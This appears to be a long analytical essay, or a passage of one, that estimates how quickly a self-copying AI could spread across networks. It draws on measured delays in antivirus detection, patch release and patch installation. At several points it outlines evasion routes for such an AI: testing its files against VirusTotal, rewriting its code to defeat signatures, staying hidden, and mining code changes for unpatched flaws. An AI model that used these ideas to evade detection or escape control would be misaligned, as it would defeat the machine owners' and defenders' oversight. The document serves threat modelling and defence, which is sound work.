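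Antivirus engines can miss malware for years after researchers have reported it. *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022) describes an antivirus scan of 2,886 malicious packages of open-source code, mostly written in JavaScript, Ruby and Python. Of the packages that no engine flagged, researchers had reported 278 more than two years earlier, including 45 more than five years earlier. Antivirus engines are generally better at recognising ordinary Windows programs than scripts, and the program that runs an AI agent and connects it to its tools could easily be a script.

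### Why a half-life describes these waits badly

Morath's figures do not fit a constant half-life. Detecting 60% within a day would require a half-life of about 18 hours. Almost nothing would then remain undetected by day 20, but 26% did. A half-life of 10.3 days would match the day 20 figure, but only 6.5% would be detected on the first day.

The waits in the VirusTotal data also don't fit a constant half-life. With a constant half-life, a median of seven days would imply a mean of about ten. The actual mean was more than twice that, because a minority of files waited very long. A mixture of delays fits the evidence better. Antivirus engines recognise many files immediately, take days or weeks to recognise others, and miss some indefinitely.

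A single outbreak has only one detection delay, and an average over thousands of malware files is a poor forecast of it. Suppose an AI starts as one copy and doubles daily. If existing antivirus engines recognise its files immediately, it may hardly spread. If the signature takes the median seven days, there will be 128 copies by then, and if it takes the mean of 23.8 days, there will be about 15 million.

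The plateau that Haq and colleagues found also limits how many machines a signature protects. If each engine protected an equal number of machines and 69% of engines blocked the AI completely, the AI could keep spreading through the remaining 31%, as it could through machines that never receive a patch. Its doubling time would be about 3.2 times as long.

### VirusTotal as a yardstick

The engines on VirusTotal differ from the products people install. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared the two versions of 36 products, using ransomware disguised so that it was new to every engine. On average, the versions disagreed about 25% to 29% of the malicious files. The VirusTotal version caught more malware for 25 products, while the desktop version raised fewer false alarms for most products. On this evidence, VirusTotal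 figures overstate what an ordinary computer would catch by scanning files. They also leave out malware that an installed product stops by watching it run, which biases them in the other direction.

Van Liebergen and colleagues note that malware developers often upload their programs to VirusTotal to see which antivirus engines detect them, then revise the programs until none does. First-day detection therefore depends partly on how much effort the attacker puts into evading it. An AI could test its own files in the same way, although each upload would give the security industry a sample.

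Researchers often use antivirus engines' later verdicts to decide which files were malicious in the first place. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and harmless if no product flags it on a rescan at least 30 days after its first upload. Malware that every engine keeps missing is labeled harmless, so this method cannot measure how much malware is never detected.

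Ten engines flagging the same file do not count as ten independent discoveries, because some companies license another company's engine or sell several products built on the same one. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts moved together, and some engines that tended to change their verdicts after others did. In 25 million reports spanning a decade, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas found that such direct links explained less of the agreement than researchers had assumed, and that the groupings changed quickly. Adding more engines helps less when they miss the same files. In CloudAV, a single engine caught an average of 52% of day-old malware, and ten engines together caught 88%. If the ten had failed independently, they would have missed less than 0.1% of the files rather than 12%.

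Antivirus engines can also stop detecting a file and later detect it again. Botacin and colleagues followed files for a month and found that more than half lost a detection by at least one engine, though more than 90% of those recovered by the end. From one day to the next, protection lapsed for about 4% of the worldwide files. Zhu and colleagues tracked 14,423 files for over a year and found that more than half of all changes of verdict reversed the next day. Old defences mostly keep their value, as the second premise of the argument requires, but they build up less steadily than a growing list of signatures would suggest.

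### How fast a signature reaches machines

Security companies can deliver updates very quickly. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to gather information about new attack techniques. The update contained an error that crashed Windows, and staff withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It crashed more than eight million devices in those 78 minutes, Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

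A working signature sent the same way would presumably have reached at least as many machines in the same time. That is within the two hours that Moore and colleagues allowed for filtering a worm like Code-Red, but those two hours also had to cover noticing the worm and writing the signature. Many vulnerable machines would also have been left unprotected, since CrowdStrike's update reached only its customers' machines that were online.

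The update went out so fast because CrowdStrike did not apply the precautions it uses for new versions of its program. The company's own staff run a new version first, then early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection updates contain settings instead of new code, and CrowdStrike designed them to respond quickly to new threats. An automatic checker was supposed to catch mistakes, but a bug in the checker let the faulty update through.

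CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small test group, and to give customers more control over when they arrive. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment stages among the changes the company had completed by August. Staging makes another mass crash less likely but adds some delay to every update. If an outbreak doubled every few hours, defenders would have a strong reason to skip the stages, which would again risk a mass crash.

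### Finding and removing the running copies

A new signature may not expose old infections, because the malware may already have switched off the antivirus software on the machines it controls. Oberheide and colleagues proposed a remedy called retrospective detection, in which a central service keeps a copy of every program that an organisation's machines have run. When a new signature arrives, the service scans this archive again and lists the machines that ran the malicious file. Finding old infections takes little longer than a search, provided the organisation kept the records.

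The usual measure of how long intruders go unnoticed is dwell time, which runs from the first break-in to its discovery. The latest figures come from investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under cover. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to intruders who hide in equipment such as routers, which often lacks the monitoring software that computers have. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

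Dwell time overlaps with the signature delay, so the two cannot be added. Staff may notice an intruder from odd network traffic without any signature, or overlook one for months after a signature exists. The figures include only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated. Ransomware gangs shorten the median because they reveal themselves when they demand payment. An AI that only needed to keep running would have no reason to reveal itself, so the espionage figure is the closer comparison in that respect. However, the AI might use far more computing power than a spy's software, and the machines' owners could notice that.

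The table shows how much a population would grow during each of these waits if nothing else held it back.

| Measured wait | Days | Growth, doubling daily | Growth, doubling every 10 days | Growth, doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median for files no engine flagged at first (van Liebergen and colleagues) | 7 | 128-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Median dwell time (Kutscher) | 14 | about 16,000-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
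| Mean for files no engine flagged at first (van Liebergen and colleagues) | 23.8 | about 15 million-fold | 5.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Mean for one company's signatures, 2006–07 (Oberheide and colleagues) | 48 | more than any network could hold | 28-fold | 3-fold |
| Median dwell time, espionage (Kutscher) | 122 | more than any network could hold | about 4,700-fold | 17-fold |

Dwell time also gives a rough value for R. If defenders found half of the copies within 14 days and shut them down at once, R would be 14 days. If every machine were vulnerable, the population would shrink only if its doubling time without shutdowns were longer than 14 days. For the espionage dwell time, the doubling time would have to be longer than four months.

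Assuming that defenders shut copies down immediately is optimistic. Security software can delete or quarantine a file automatically, but some malware survives this. Kutscher describes Brickstorm, a hidden program that spies install on network equipment and that routinely survives standard clean-ups and restarts. It has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find it, they can no longer see how it got in.

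The recovery from the CrowdStrike failure shows how quickly repairs can go in favourable conditions. Owners knew which machines had failed and wanted them back, and nothing resisted the repair. Many machines returned within hours, and about 99% of the affected company's Windows installations were online ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). If the share of machines offline fell from 100% to 1% in ten days, its half-life was about a day and a half. Removing a program that hides and can reinfect cleaned machines from any remaining copy would probably take longer.

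### When every copy looks different

The simplest kind of signature is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a whole file. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, so a hash of one copy won't match the others if the program alters every copy. A signature for a shorter stretch of code still matches copies that retain that stretch. Other fingerprints describe a file's structure and are alike for similar files.

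Self-altering malware is already common. In one year VirusTotal received 7.9 million different files from a single family, Virlock, although van Liebergen and colleagues found it on only about 3,300 devices in an antivirus company's records. Antivirus engines often recognise altered files, and the researchers could use the engines' verdicts to assign 62% of new files to a family at the first scan. By grouping files with the same structural fingerprint, they also found 190,000 probably malicious files that no engine had flagged. Much of this variation leaves a recognisable structure, but an AI that could rewrite its program from scratch might not. Kutscher reports that some malware, including Promptflux and Promptsteal, already queries language models while running in order to evade detection.

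Tests by Joyce and colleagues suggest how much such novelty might hinder detection. They trained a machine-learning detector on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. They also scored it on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every malicious file as more suspicious than every harmless one. It scored 0.997 on ordinary malware, 0.90 on families it had never seen, and 0.57 on 6,315 malicious files that all of VirusTotal's engines had missed at first. A small share of malicious files in a test lowers this score, but that cannot explain the 0.57, because the test with unseen families had even fewer malicious files.

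An AI's weights might be easier to recognise than its program, since they can fill many gigabytes and each copy that runs on its own needs them. Encrypting the file or slightly changing the weights would still prevent a simple hash from matching. The EMBER2024 results offer little guidance on detecting weights, because the collection excludes files larger than 100 megabytes.

Behavioural detection looks at what a program does, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts. An AI could rewrite its code, but it would still have to search for machines, break into them and start new copies. In laboratory tests, behavioural detectors based on machine learning catch about 95% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kaya, Chen and colleagues tested such detectors on recordings from real users' computers in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024).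 Detectors trained in the laboratory caught about 17% of malware, and those trained on recordings from real computers caught about 49%. Improved training methods raised these figures to 22% and 52%.

Part of the gap arose because programs behave differently from one computer to another, and much malware hides its activity when it detects a test environment. The malware in the recordings had also already got past a commercial product's other defences, so Kaya and colleagues measured how well behavioural detection works as a last line of defence, rather than how much malware a complete product stops. An AI that had already evaded signature-based detection would face behavioural detection in the same role.

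False alarms limit how far defenders can automate the response. Among files that occur on only one device, harmless ones outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1, according to earlier work that van Liebergen and colleagues cite. At that ratio, a detector that caught 49% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files would raise about eight false alarms for every five correct detections. Few companies would let it delete files without a person checking, but checking may take too long. Kutscher reports that criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group, and that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

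AI could do some of the checking. Microsoft's Project Ire uses language models and analysis tools to examine a suspicious file and judge whether it is malicious, with evidence that staff can review. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports that, on a public set of Windows drivers (programs that let Windows control hardware), the system found 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. Microsoft says that in at least one case the evidence was strong enough to justify automatic blocking. A harder trial used nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. TechRepublic's *Project Ire* reports that 89% of the files the system flagged in that trial were malicious, but that it found only about 26% of the malware, so the rest would still have had to wait for a person. These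 were early tests, from 2025, and language models have improved considerably since.

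## The delay before a patch is released

An AI that rewrites its own files may get past signatures, but it still needs a way into each machine. If it enters through a software flaw, a patch for that flaw keeps it out whatever its files look like. Someone has to write the patch first, and that delay is part of the response lag L. Published figures for this delay range from nine days to almost five years, mainly because researchers measure it between different events.

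### Four starting dates

A flaw begins with a programmer's mistake in the code. Later, someone finds it, someone tells the software's maker, and the public learns of it. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) gives the dates for Stagefright, an Android flaw that affected almost a billion devices. Someone had found it by April 2015, it became public in July, and a patch followed in August. The patch took about four months counted from discovery, or about one month counted from publication.

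When the lag L starts depends on how the AI gets in. If it uses a flaw that is already public, the patch may be out too, in which case L is close to zero and the outcome depends on how quickly machines install it. If the AI finds an unknown flaw by itself, L starts with its first break-in and includes the time defenders need to notice the intrusion and work out how it happened. Studies of patch release leave that time out because they start counting when a flaw is reported or announced.

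Huang and colleagues timed the patches for 131 flaws in five open-source programs, including the Apache web server. They counted from when a flaw was disclosed, or when someone filed a bug report about it, to when the patch came out. The five programs' averages ranged from 9 to 73 days, and the mean of those averages was 52 days. Across all 131 flaws, the mean was about 58 days. Developers patched 43% of the flaws within a week and another 23% within a month, so the median was between a week and a month. The remaining third took longer than a month, which raised the average.

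Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, found a median delay of 34 days in a much larger sample. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. The researchers searched the change histories of open-source projects for these numbers and collected nearly 63,000 cases of a project dealing with a flaw. They measured each delay from the first public trace of the flaw to the last code change that mentioned its number in the project concerned. The first trace was either the catalogue entry or the first such change in any project. A flaw in shared code can therefore count once for every project that had to adopt the repair. One case in five was still open after 150 days. The study excluded repairs that took more than a year, so its median is somewhat too short. The median was about 28 days for flaws that an attacker can reach over a network, the kind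 a worm needs, and 67 days for flaws that require access to the machine itself.

Other researchers have measured the delay from when a flaw is privately reported to the developers. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, cite a study of JavaScript packages in which the median fix came 11 days after the report. In a similar study of Python packages, developers fixed 41% of the flaws only after they became public, and the median delay from the first report was two months.

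Sridharkumar and colleagues studied unusually slow cases, in which at least a year passed between the first trace of a flaw in a project's records and its entry in the catalogue. About 15% of the flaws they could trace met that condition. They examined 94 of these by hand and found a median of nine days to patch the flaw but 619 days to disclose it. Developers had often fixed the code quickly and then told nobody, misjudged how serious the flaw was, or reported it late. Anyone who read the code changes could have learned of such a flaw long before users heard that they needed an update.

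*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) reports the longest delay from disclosure to patch, with a mean of 1,732 days and a median of 1,335. Its database does not record patch dates, so the paper uses the date of the last edit to each flaw's record. That edit may be a corrected severity score or an added link, made many years after the patch came out. The mean of nearly five years is therefore a poor measure of how long makers take. The same paper notes that developers patched Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in widely used encryption software, within two days. A more useful measurement in the paper is the average time from reserving a catalogue number, which usually happens when someone reports a flaw privately, to publishing the entry. It fell from over 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024.

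Patches normally take weeks, but a spreading AI would be an emergency, so software makers may take closer to the two days needed for Heartbleed. If the number of copies doubled daily, it would grow fourfold in two days and, if the network were large enough, about 17 billion-fold in 34 days. If it doubled every ten days, it would grow by 15% in two days and about elevenfold in 34.

### What takes the time

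To produce a patch, developers first triage the report, deciding whether it describes a real flaw and how urgent it is. They then write the fix and test whether it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Huang and colleagues found bug reports detailed enough to time these steps for 21 flaws. In the eight cases where the patch took more than a day to create, writing the fix accounted for 89% of the time, and triage and testing for the other 11%.

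The division is rough, because the reports seldom showed when a developer or tester began work. Huang and colleagues counted all the time between the first and last attempts at a patch as writing. If a tester rejected the first attempt and the developer took three weeks to reply, those weeks counted toward the 89%. Nine of the 21 flaws needed between two and six attempts. For one flaw in ProFTPD, a program for transferring files, the fifth attempt came 96 days after the first, and one of the testers' last comments still reported a bug.

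The patches were short, changing an average of 54 lines of code in two files, so most of the effort presumably went into understanding the flaw and checking the repair. Having more developers doesn't necessarily make patching faster. In the data of Przymus and colleagues, projects with more than a thousand contributors had a median delay of 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 days for smaller ones. Large projects may have harder code and more users to protect, so their size alone may not explain the longer delay.

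### When attackers start before the patch

Mandiant measures how soon attackers use a flaw by its time to exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. The number is negative if exploitation comes first. The mean was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of −1 day for 2024, and Kutscher gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025.

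A time to exploit of −7 days means a response lag of seven days if the outbreak starts with the first exploitation. If the value is positive, some machines install the patch before the attack begins. The table shows the results of applying the formula for gradual patching to Mandiant's averages, with the same half-life of 18.5 days as before. The calculation assumes that there is one flaw, that no copies are removed, and that the outbreak begins exactly at the average time to exploit.

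| Period | Mean time to exploit | Machines still vulnerable at the start | Copies from one, doubling daily | Copies from one, doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 9% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 30% | about 260 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 5 days | 83% | about 4.6 million | 4.6 |
| 2024 | −1 day | 100% | about 217 million | 7 |
| 2025 | −7 days | 100% | more than any network could hold | 10 |

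Between 2018 and 2023, patches lost most of the protection they offered against an AI that doubles daily. Even at the 2025 figure, an AI that doubles every ten days would make only about ten copies through any one flaw.

However, these averages combine flaws exploited before a patch existed, called zero-days, with flaws exploited afterwards. The 2023 data included 97 zero-days and 41 flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a summary for Google (matthewnichols, 2024). As an invented example, if attackers exploited 70% of flaws ten days before the patch and 30% forty days after it, the mean would be five days after the patch, even though nobody exploited any flaw within a month after its patch. If attackers then began exploiting the zero-days 27 days before the patch instead of ten, the mean would drop to about −7 days, with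 no change in how fast they exploited patched flaws.

Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the low figure for 2023 partly to a larger share of zero-days and partly to faster exploitation after disclosure, and both seem to have contributed to the real decline. Victims often don't publish when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, so CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* describes the 2023 numbers as conservative. Exploitation probably started earlier than the records show.

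The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured a different delay, from a flaw's publication to its addition to the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited flaws. The median was 5 days and the mean 28.5 in 2025, down from 8.5 and 61 in 2024. A few slow cases raised the means far above the medians. Like Mandiant's averages, these figures exclude the great majority of flaws, which are not known to have been exploited.

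The number of zero-days has not risen nearly as steeply as the fall in time to exploit might suggest. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The counts include only those that somebody discovered and disclosed, and Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at concealing some kinds. But a small number can do a great deal of damage. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business software that companies expose to the internet. One was in Oracle's E-Business Suite. Attackers were exploiting it by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, and Charrier and colleagues found suspicious activity from 10 July.

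### Patches that show attackers where to look

In 2026 the growth in exploited flaws has come mainly from those that makers had already patched. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) analyses disclosures and attacks from January to August. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 newly disclosed flaws a month in that period, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. By subtraction, the flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to seven.

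Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study published material than to look for new flaws. A patch is useful to them because comparing the program before and after the update shows which lines the maker changed, and often what was wrong with them. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, describes an AI framework that Google discovered in November 2026 and that somebody had designed for this purpose. When a patch is released, attackers can therefore start learning from it as soon as defenders can start installing it.

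Mandiant's average is an imperfect measure of danger. A flaw that attackers exploit four days after the patch counts as +4 in the average. If AI makes such cases more common, the mean may rise from −7 towards zero even as defenders face more attacks.

The news report *Google* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust that an AI research agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were within seven days. If the patch came out on the day of disclosure and machines installed it with a half-life of 18.5 days, 86% of them were still vulnerable when the first group began. The AI had found the flaw to help defenders, but its discovery also helped attackers until machines had the update.

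Attackers have also used AI to build a zero-day exploit. In May 2026 Google reported what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the first confirmed case. The criminals' exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. They planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch in time. The criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them.

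Open-source developers often agree to keep a flaw secret while they prepare the patch, but even this embargo may no longer work well. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a maintainer of the programming language OCaml who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. The maintainer's AI agents found it from that description, well before the public patch. A leaked remark or an oddly worded code change could give an attacker the same hint. Such changes are often visible. In the sample of Przymus and colleagues, about 22,800 of the 63,000 repairs were made before the flaw's catalogue entry was published.

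One maintainer's experience does not show how often a hint is enough, especially since he knew the code unusually well. If a hint is often sufficient, L for a self-copying AI could be longer than the zero-day figures imply. The AI could watch thousands of open projects for hints of flaws and begin spreading while the developers were still testing their fix.

### Can AI write the patches?

AI that finds flaws can also shorten the time a software maker takes to release a patch. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, writes that Google has used AI tools such as Big Sleep and CodeMender to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. DeSouza expects AI checks during development to make new code harder to attack than ever, after a dangerous period in which attackers can search the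 old code. That forecast comes from a company that sells such tools, and deSouza doesn't say how long it takes to fix a flaw after finding it.

Based on figures from Huang and colleagues, a 52-day wait for a patch would shrink to roughly six days if AI eliminated the time spent writing it and triage and testing took as long as before. An AI intruder that doubled daily would still grow about fiftyfold before the patch came out, while one that doubled every ten days would grow by about half. This estimate applies a share measured on eight flaws to a larger group. It also optimistically assumes that AI could eliminate all of the writing time, which included waits for testers and repeated attempts. But it suggests that writing patches faster could largely solve the problem of release delays for a slowly spreading AI, though not for a fast one.

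Testing would then take up most of the remaining delay. Software makers could skip some of it, but the CrowdStrike crash of 2024 showed the danger of sending an unchecked change to millions of machines. An AI could run tests and review another AI's patch, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough before release, especially for software in hospitals or power stations.

A temporary workaround can be quicker than a full patch, because it doesn't have to preserve everything the program does. Some programs have a setting that turns off the part containing the flaw, but Huang and colleagues found one for only 25% of the flaws they examined. Their system, Talos, adds such settings automatically. When one is turned on, the program skips the faulty function and runs its existing error-handling code, as though an ordinary error had occurred there. The developer needs to know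 only which function has the flaw, which a crash report usually shows.

Talos blocked the attack in all 11 real cases the researchers tested. They estimate that it could neutralise 75% of potential flaws in the programs they tested, and that users would lose only minor features in about 71% of those cases. By these estimates, Talos could neutralise about 54% of potential flaws with only minor features lost, roughly twice the coverage of existing settings. If the maker built the switches in beforehand, users could turn one on without installing new software, which would also shorten the later delay. However, an AI that found a new flaw would be attacking the maker's code before anyone knew which switch to use.

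It is less certain whether makers can handle the number of reports. According to Greig, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Woollacott reports that the most dangerous flaws, which Google calls high-risk, grew from 131 to 350, still only 3% of the total. CISA had counted more than 67,000 new catalogue entries by September. Attackers had exploited 141 of the year's flaws by the end of August, or about one in 500. Makers could concentrate on very few flaws if they knew which ones attackers would choose, but an AI looking for a way in could choose any flaw on the list.

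The rising number of reported flaws matters because new flaws use up patching capacity, as in the model by Cosandal and colleagues. A software maker that can fix 100 flaws a month and receives 50 reports has half its capacity left for its backlog. If the reports double, it has none left, and any further increase makes the queue grow without limit. AI can raise capacity by writing patches, but it can also add to the reports by finding flaws. The balance depends on which improves faster and on how many patches people can approve.

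DeSouza argues that security staff who sort reports by hand will not keep up, and that most organisations could not repair every flaw even before the recent increase. Large software companies can buy automation and pay reviewers, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may receive AI-written bug reports without having an equally strong AI to help handle them. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, the OCaml maintainer was using commercially available models and publicly asked for access through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defenders. His proposals included developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and filtering out attacks in the network until a patch is ready.

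Some projects have nobody to make such changes. Lack of maintenance was one of the three most common reasons for delay among the 94 slow cases, and Sridharkumar and colleagues could trace no patch for 22 of those cases. An AI could write a repair for abandoned software in minutes, but users would receive it only if someone with control of the project released it or another group took over the code.

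## The delay before machines are patched

A patch does not protect a machine until a person or an automatic updater installs it. The patch-adoption half-life H describes this delay, which varies greatly by type of machine. Most Windows computers that update automatically have received a patch within a day of its release, while companies have typically taken more than seven months to patch a flaw in their routers.

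### How researchers measure adoption

Researchers measure patch adoption by checking the same machines repeatedly. A scanner queries the machines over the network, or security software running on them reports which programs are installed. The researchers then plot a survival curve, which shows the share of machines still vulnerable after a given number of days. The half-life is the time the curve takes to fall to 50%.

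Some machines leave the study before anyone sees whether their owners patch them. Excluding them would make patching look faster than it is, because machines that take longer to patch are more likely to leave first. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues used a standard remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts each of these machines as vulnerable until its last report and then removes it from the calculation. Suppose 40 of 100 machines install a patch in the first week, leaving 60% vulnerable. If 20 of the remaining 60 then stop reporting, and 10 of the last 40 install the patch in the second week, the estimated share still vulnerable falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%.

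If some machines never get the patch, the curve stays above zero however long the study lasts. The average wait then means little because it depends on when the researchers stop watching. The median still works if at least half of the machines eventually get the patch.

Nappa and colleagues tracked 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, using five years of reports from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows machines. The median update took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines. That figure appears to exclude the 22% of updates that never reached half during the study, since only 54% of all updates reached half within 100 days.

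### Early half-lives

In the 2000s the security company Qualys, which scans its customers' machines for known flaws, published the half-lives of those flaws as "laws of vulnerabilities". Nappa and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 million Qualys scans in which flaws that attackers could reach over a network declined roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 20 to 30 days. Patches released on an irregular schedule spread more slowly, and some flaws did not decline.

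An outbreak can prompt people to patch sooner. Another study followed a 2002 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and found a half-life of 6.3 days. Owners installed the patch in two waves, one after the flaw became public and another after the release of Slapper, a worm that exploited it. Most of the patching in each wave happened within two weeks, and almost none happened after a month.

In a later, less encouraging case, attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player when it became public in April 2011, and their attacks surged in mid-May. A new wave of patching began ten days after the surge, when 86% of machines were still vulnerable, but it faded before half of them had the update.

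### Known exploited flaws in 2025

According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), companies completely fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue in the year from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Companies partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and left 16% untouched, as reported in CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

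Qualys supplied records for Verizon's analysis and published a longer analysis as an appendix to *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). The longer analysis covers about a billion records from four years. Each record is for one flaw on one machine, which Qualys calls an instance. The table shows the share of instances still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. The last column gives the half-life that would produce the fall in that share since the row above.

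| Days after listing | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 | Half-life over the interval, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 86% | – |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 21 days |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 280 | 6.4% | 9.7% | 210 days |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | about 780 days |

The half-life of 18.5 days in earlier examples is calculated from the 35% of instances still open on day 28. The calculation assumes that every instance was open at the start and that the number still open falls exponentially, so 2^(−28/H) = 0.35. H is then 28 / log₂(1/0.35), or 28/1.51, which is 18.5 days. The same calculation for 2023–24 gives 14.8 days.

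Organisations had fixed about 14% of instances by the day CISA listed the flaw, so the assumption that all of them were open at the start is slightly wrong. Over the first four weeks, the share still open fell almost exponentially from 86%, with a half-life of about 22 days.

Patching then slowed sharply. After 364 days, 47 million of the original 527 million instances were still open. If the half-life had stayed at 18.5 days, about 3% would have been open after 91 days and only about 630 instances after 364 days. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between days 280 and 364, so few of the remaining instances were being patched.

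This tail lets an outbreak grow much larger. The number of doublings that gradual patching allows is the area under the survival curve divided by the doubling time. Over the first year that area is about 67 days, compared with 27 days for an exponential curve with a half-life of 18.5 days. An AI that doubled every ten days would therefore make about a hundred copies through one flaw in a year, instead of the six it would make under the exponential curve.

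The share of instances that stay unpatched for months is uncertain. The main part of Qualys's report, which uses calendar years, shows 12% of critical instances still open 90 days after listing, compared with 21% at 91 days in the appendix. Qualys expects the change of dates to make only a slight difference, so the main report may cover a narrower set of flaws. The share also varies by flaw. A year after disclosure, about 15% of affected systems still had a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, but only about 4% of machines in an average organisation still had Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool. A single outbreak would therefore depend on how quickly the flaw it used was patched.

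### Why the medians differ

Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days. The figures measure different things, so this does not necessarily contradict Verizon's 43 days or the finding that a third of instances were still open after four weeks.

The nine-day median counts from when a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine, and it covers only the instances that were eventually closed, about 91% of the total. Half of those, or about 46% of all instances, had closed by the ninth day after detection. That fits the Qualys survival curve that starts at detection, which shows 40% closed by the seventh day.

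The 35% of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw includes those that nobody closed. Closed instances took a median of 13 days from the listing. A company may close most instances soon after a scanner reports them and still have many open a month after the listing, because some take very long to close and others are found late.

Verizon's 43-day median is the time taken to fix a flaw across a whole organisation. Verizon counts partly fixed flaws separately, which implies that a flaw counts as fully fixed only when the last affected machine is safe. That machine takes much longer than a typical one. If an organisation has 20 affected machines and patches each independently, with a half-life of nine days, the median wait for the last one is about 44 days. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, so the 43-day median presumably leaves out the flaws they never finished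 fixing.

The curve for individual machines is the better guide to how fast an AI could spread, because every unpatched machine is a possible target. The figure for whole organisations matters more for removing the AI, since one forgotten machine could let it back into a network that staff had otherwise cleaned.

### Automatic updates, servers and embedded devices

Several programs began updating silently while Nappa and colleagues were collecting data, so they could compare silent updates with those that needed the user's help. Silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in a median of 27 days, and the others took 41. The figures for Adobe Reader were 62 and 97 days. The type of user mattered at least as much. Updates reached half of security analysts' machines in 18 days, although the study identified only 369 such machines.

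Google's browser Chrome, which had updated itself since its first version, was patched the fastest of the ten programs. A typical Chrome update reached half of the machines in 15 days but took 246 days to reach 90%. An earlier study, based on visits to Google's websites, found that 97% of Chrome browsers in use had a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute most of the difference to copies of Chrome that people had installed but rarely opened, which never appeared in Google's records.

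A worm could exploit an unused browser, even though the browser doesn't answer messages from the network. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that make a machine run an old version of a program that its owner has forgotten. In one, the attacker sends a video file that opens in Adobe Air, a program with its own copy of the Flash code. This works even if the owner has patched Flash in the browser, so a machine can count as patched and still be vulnerable. About half of the people with the Flash plug-in also had Adobe Air.

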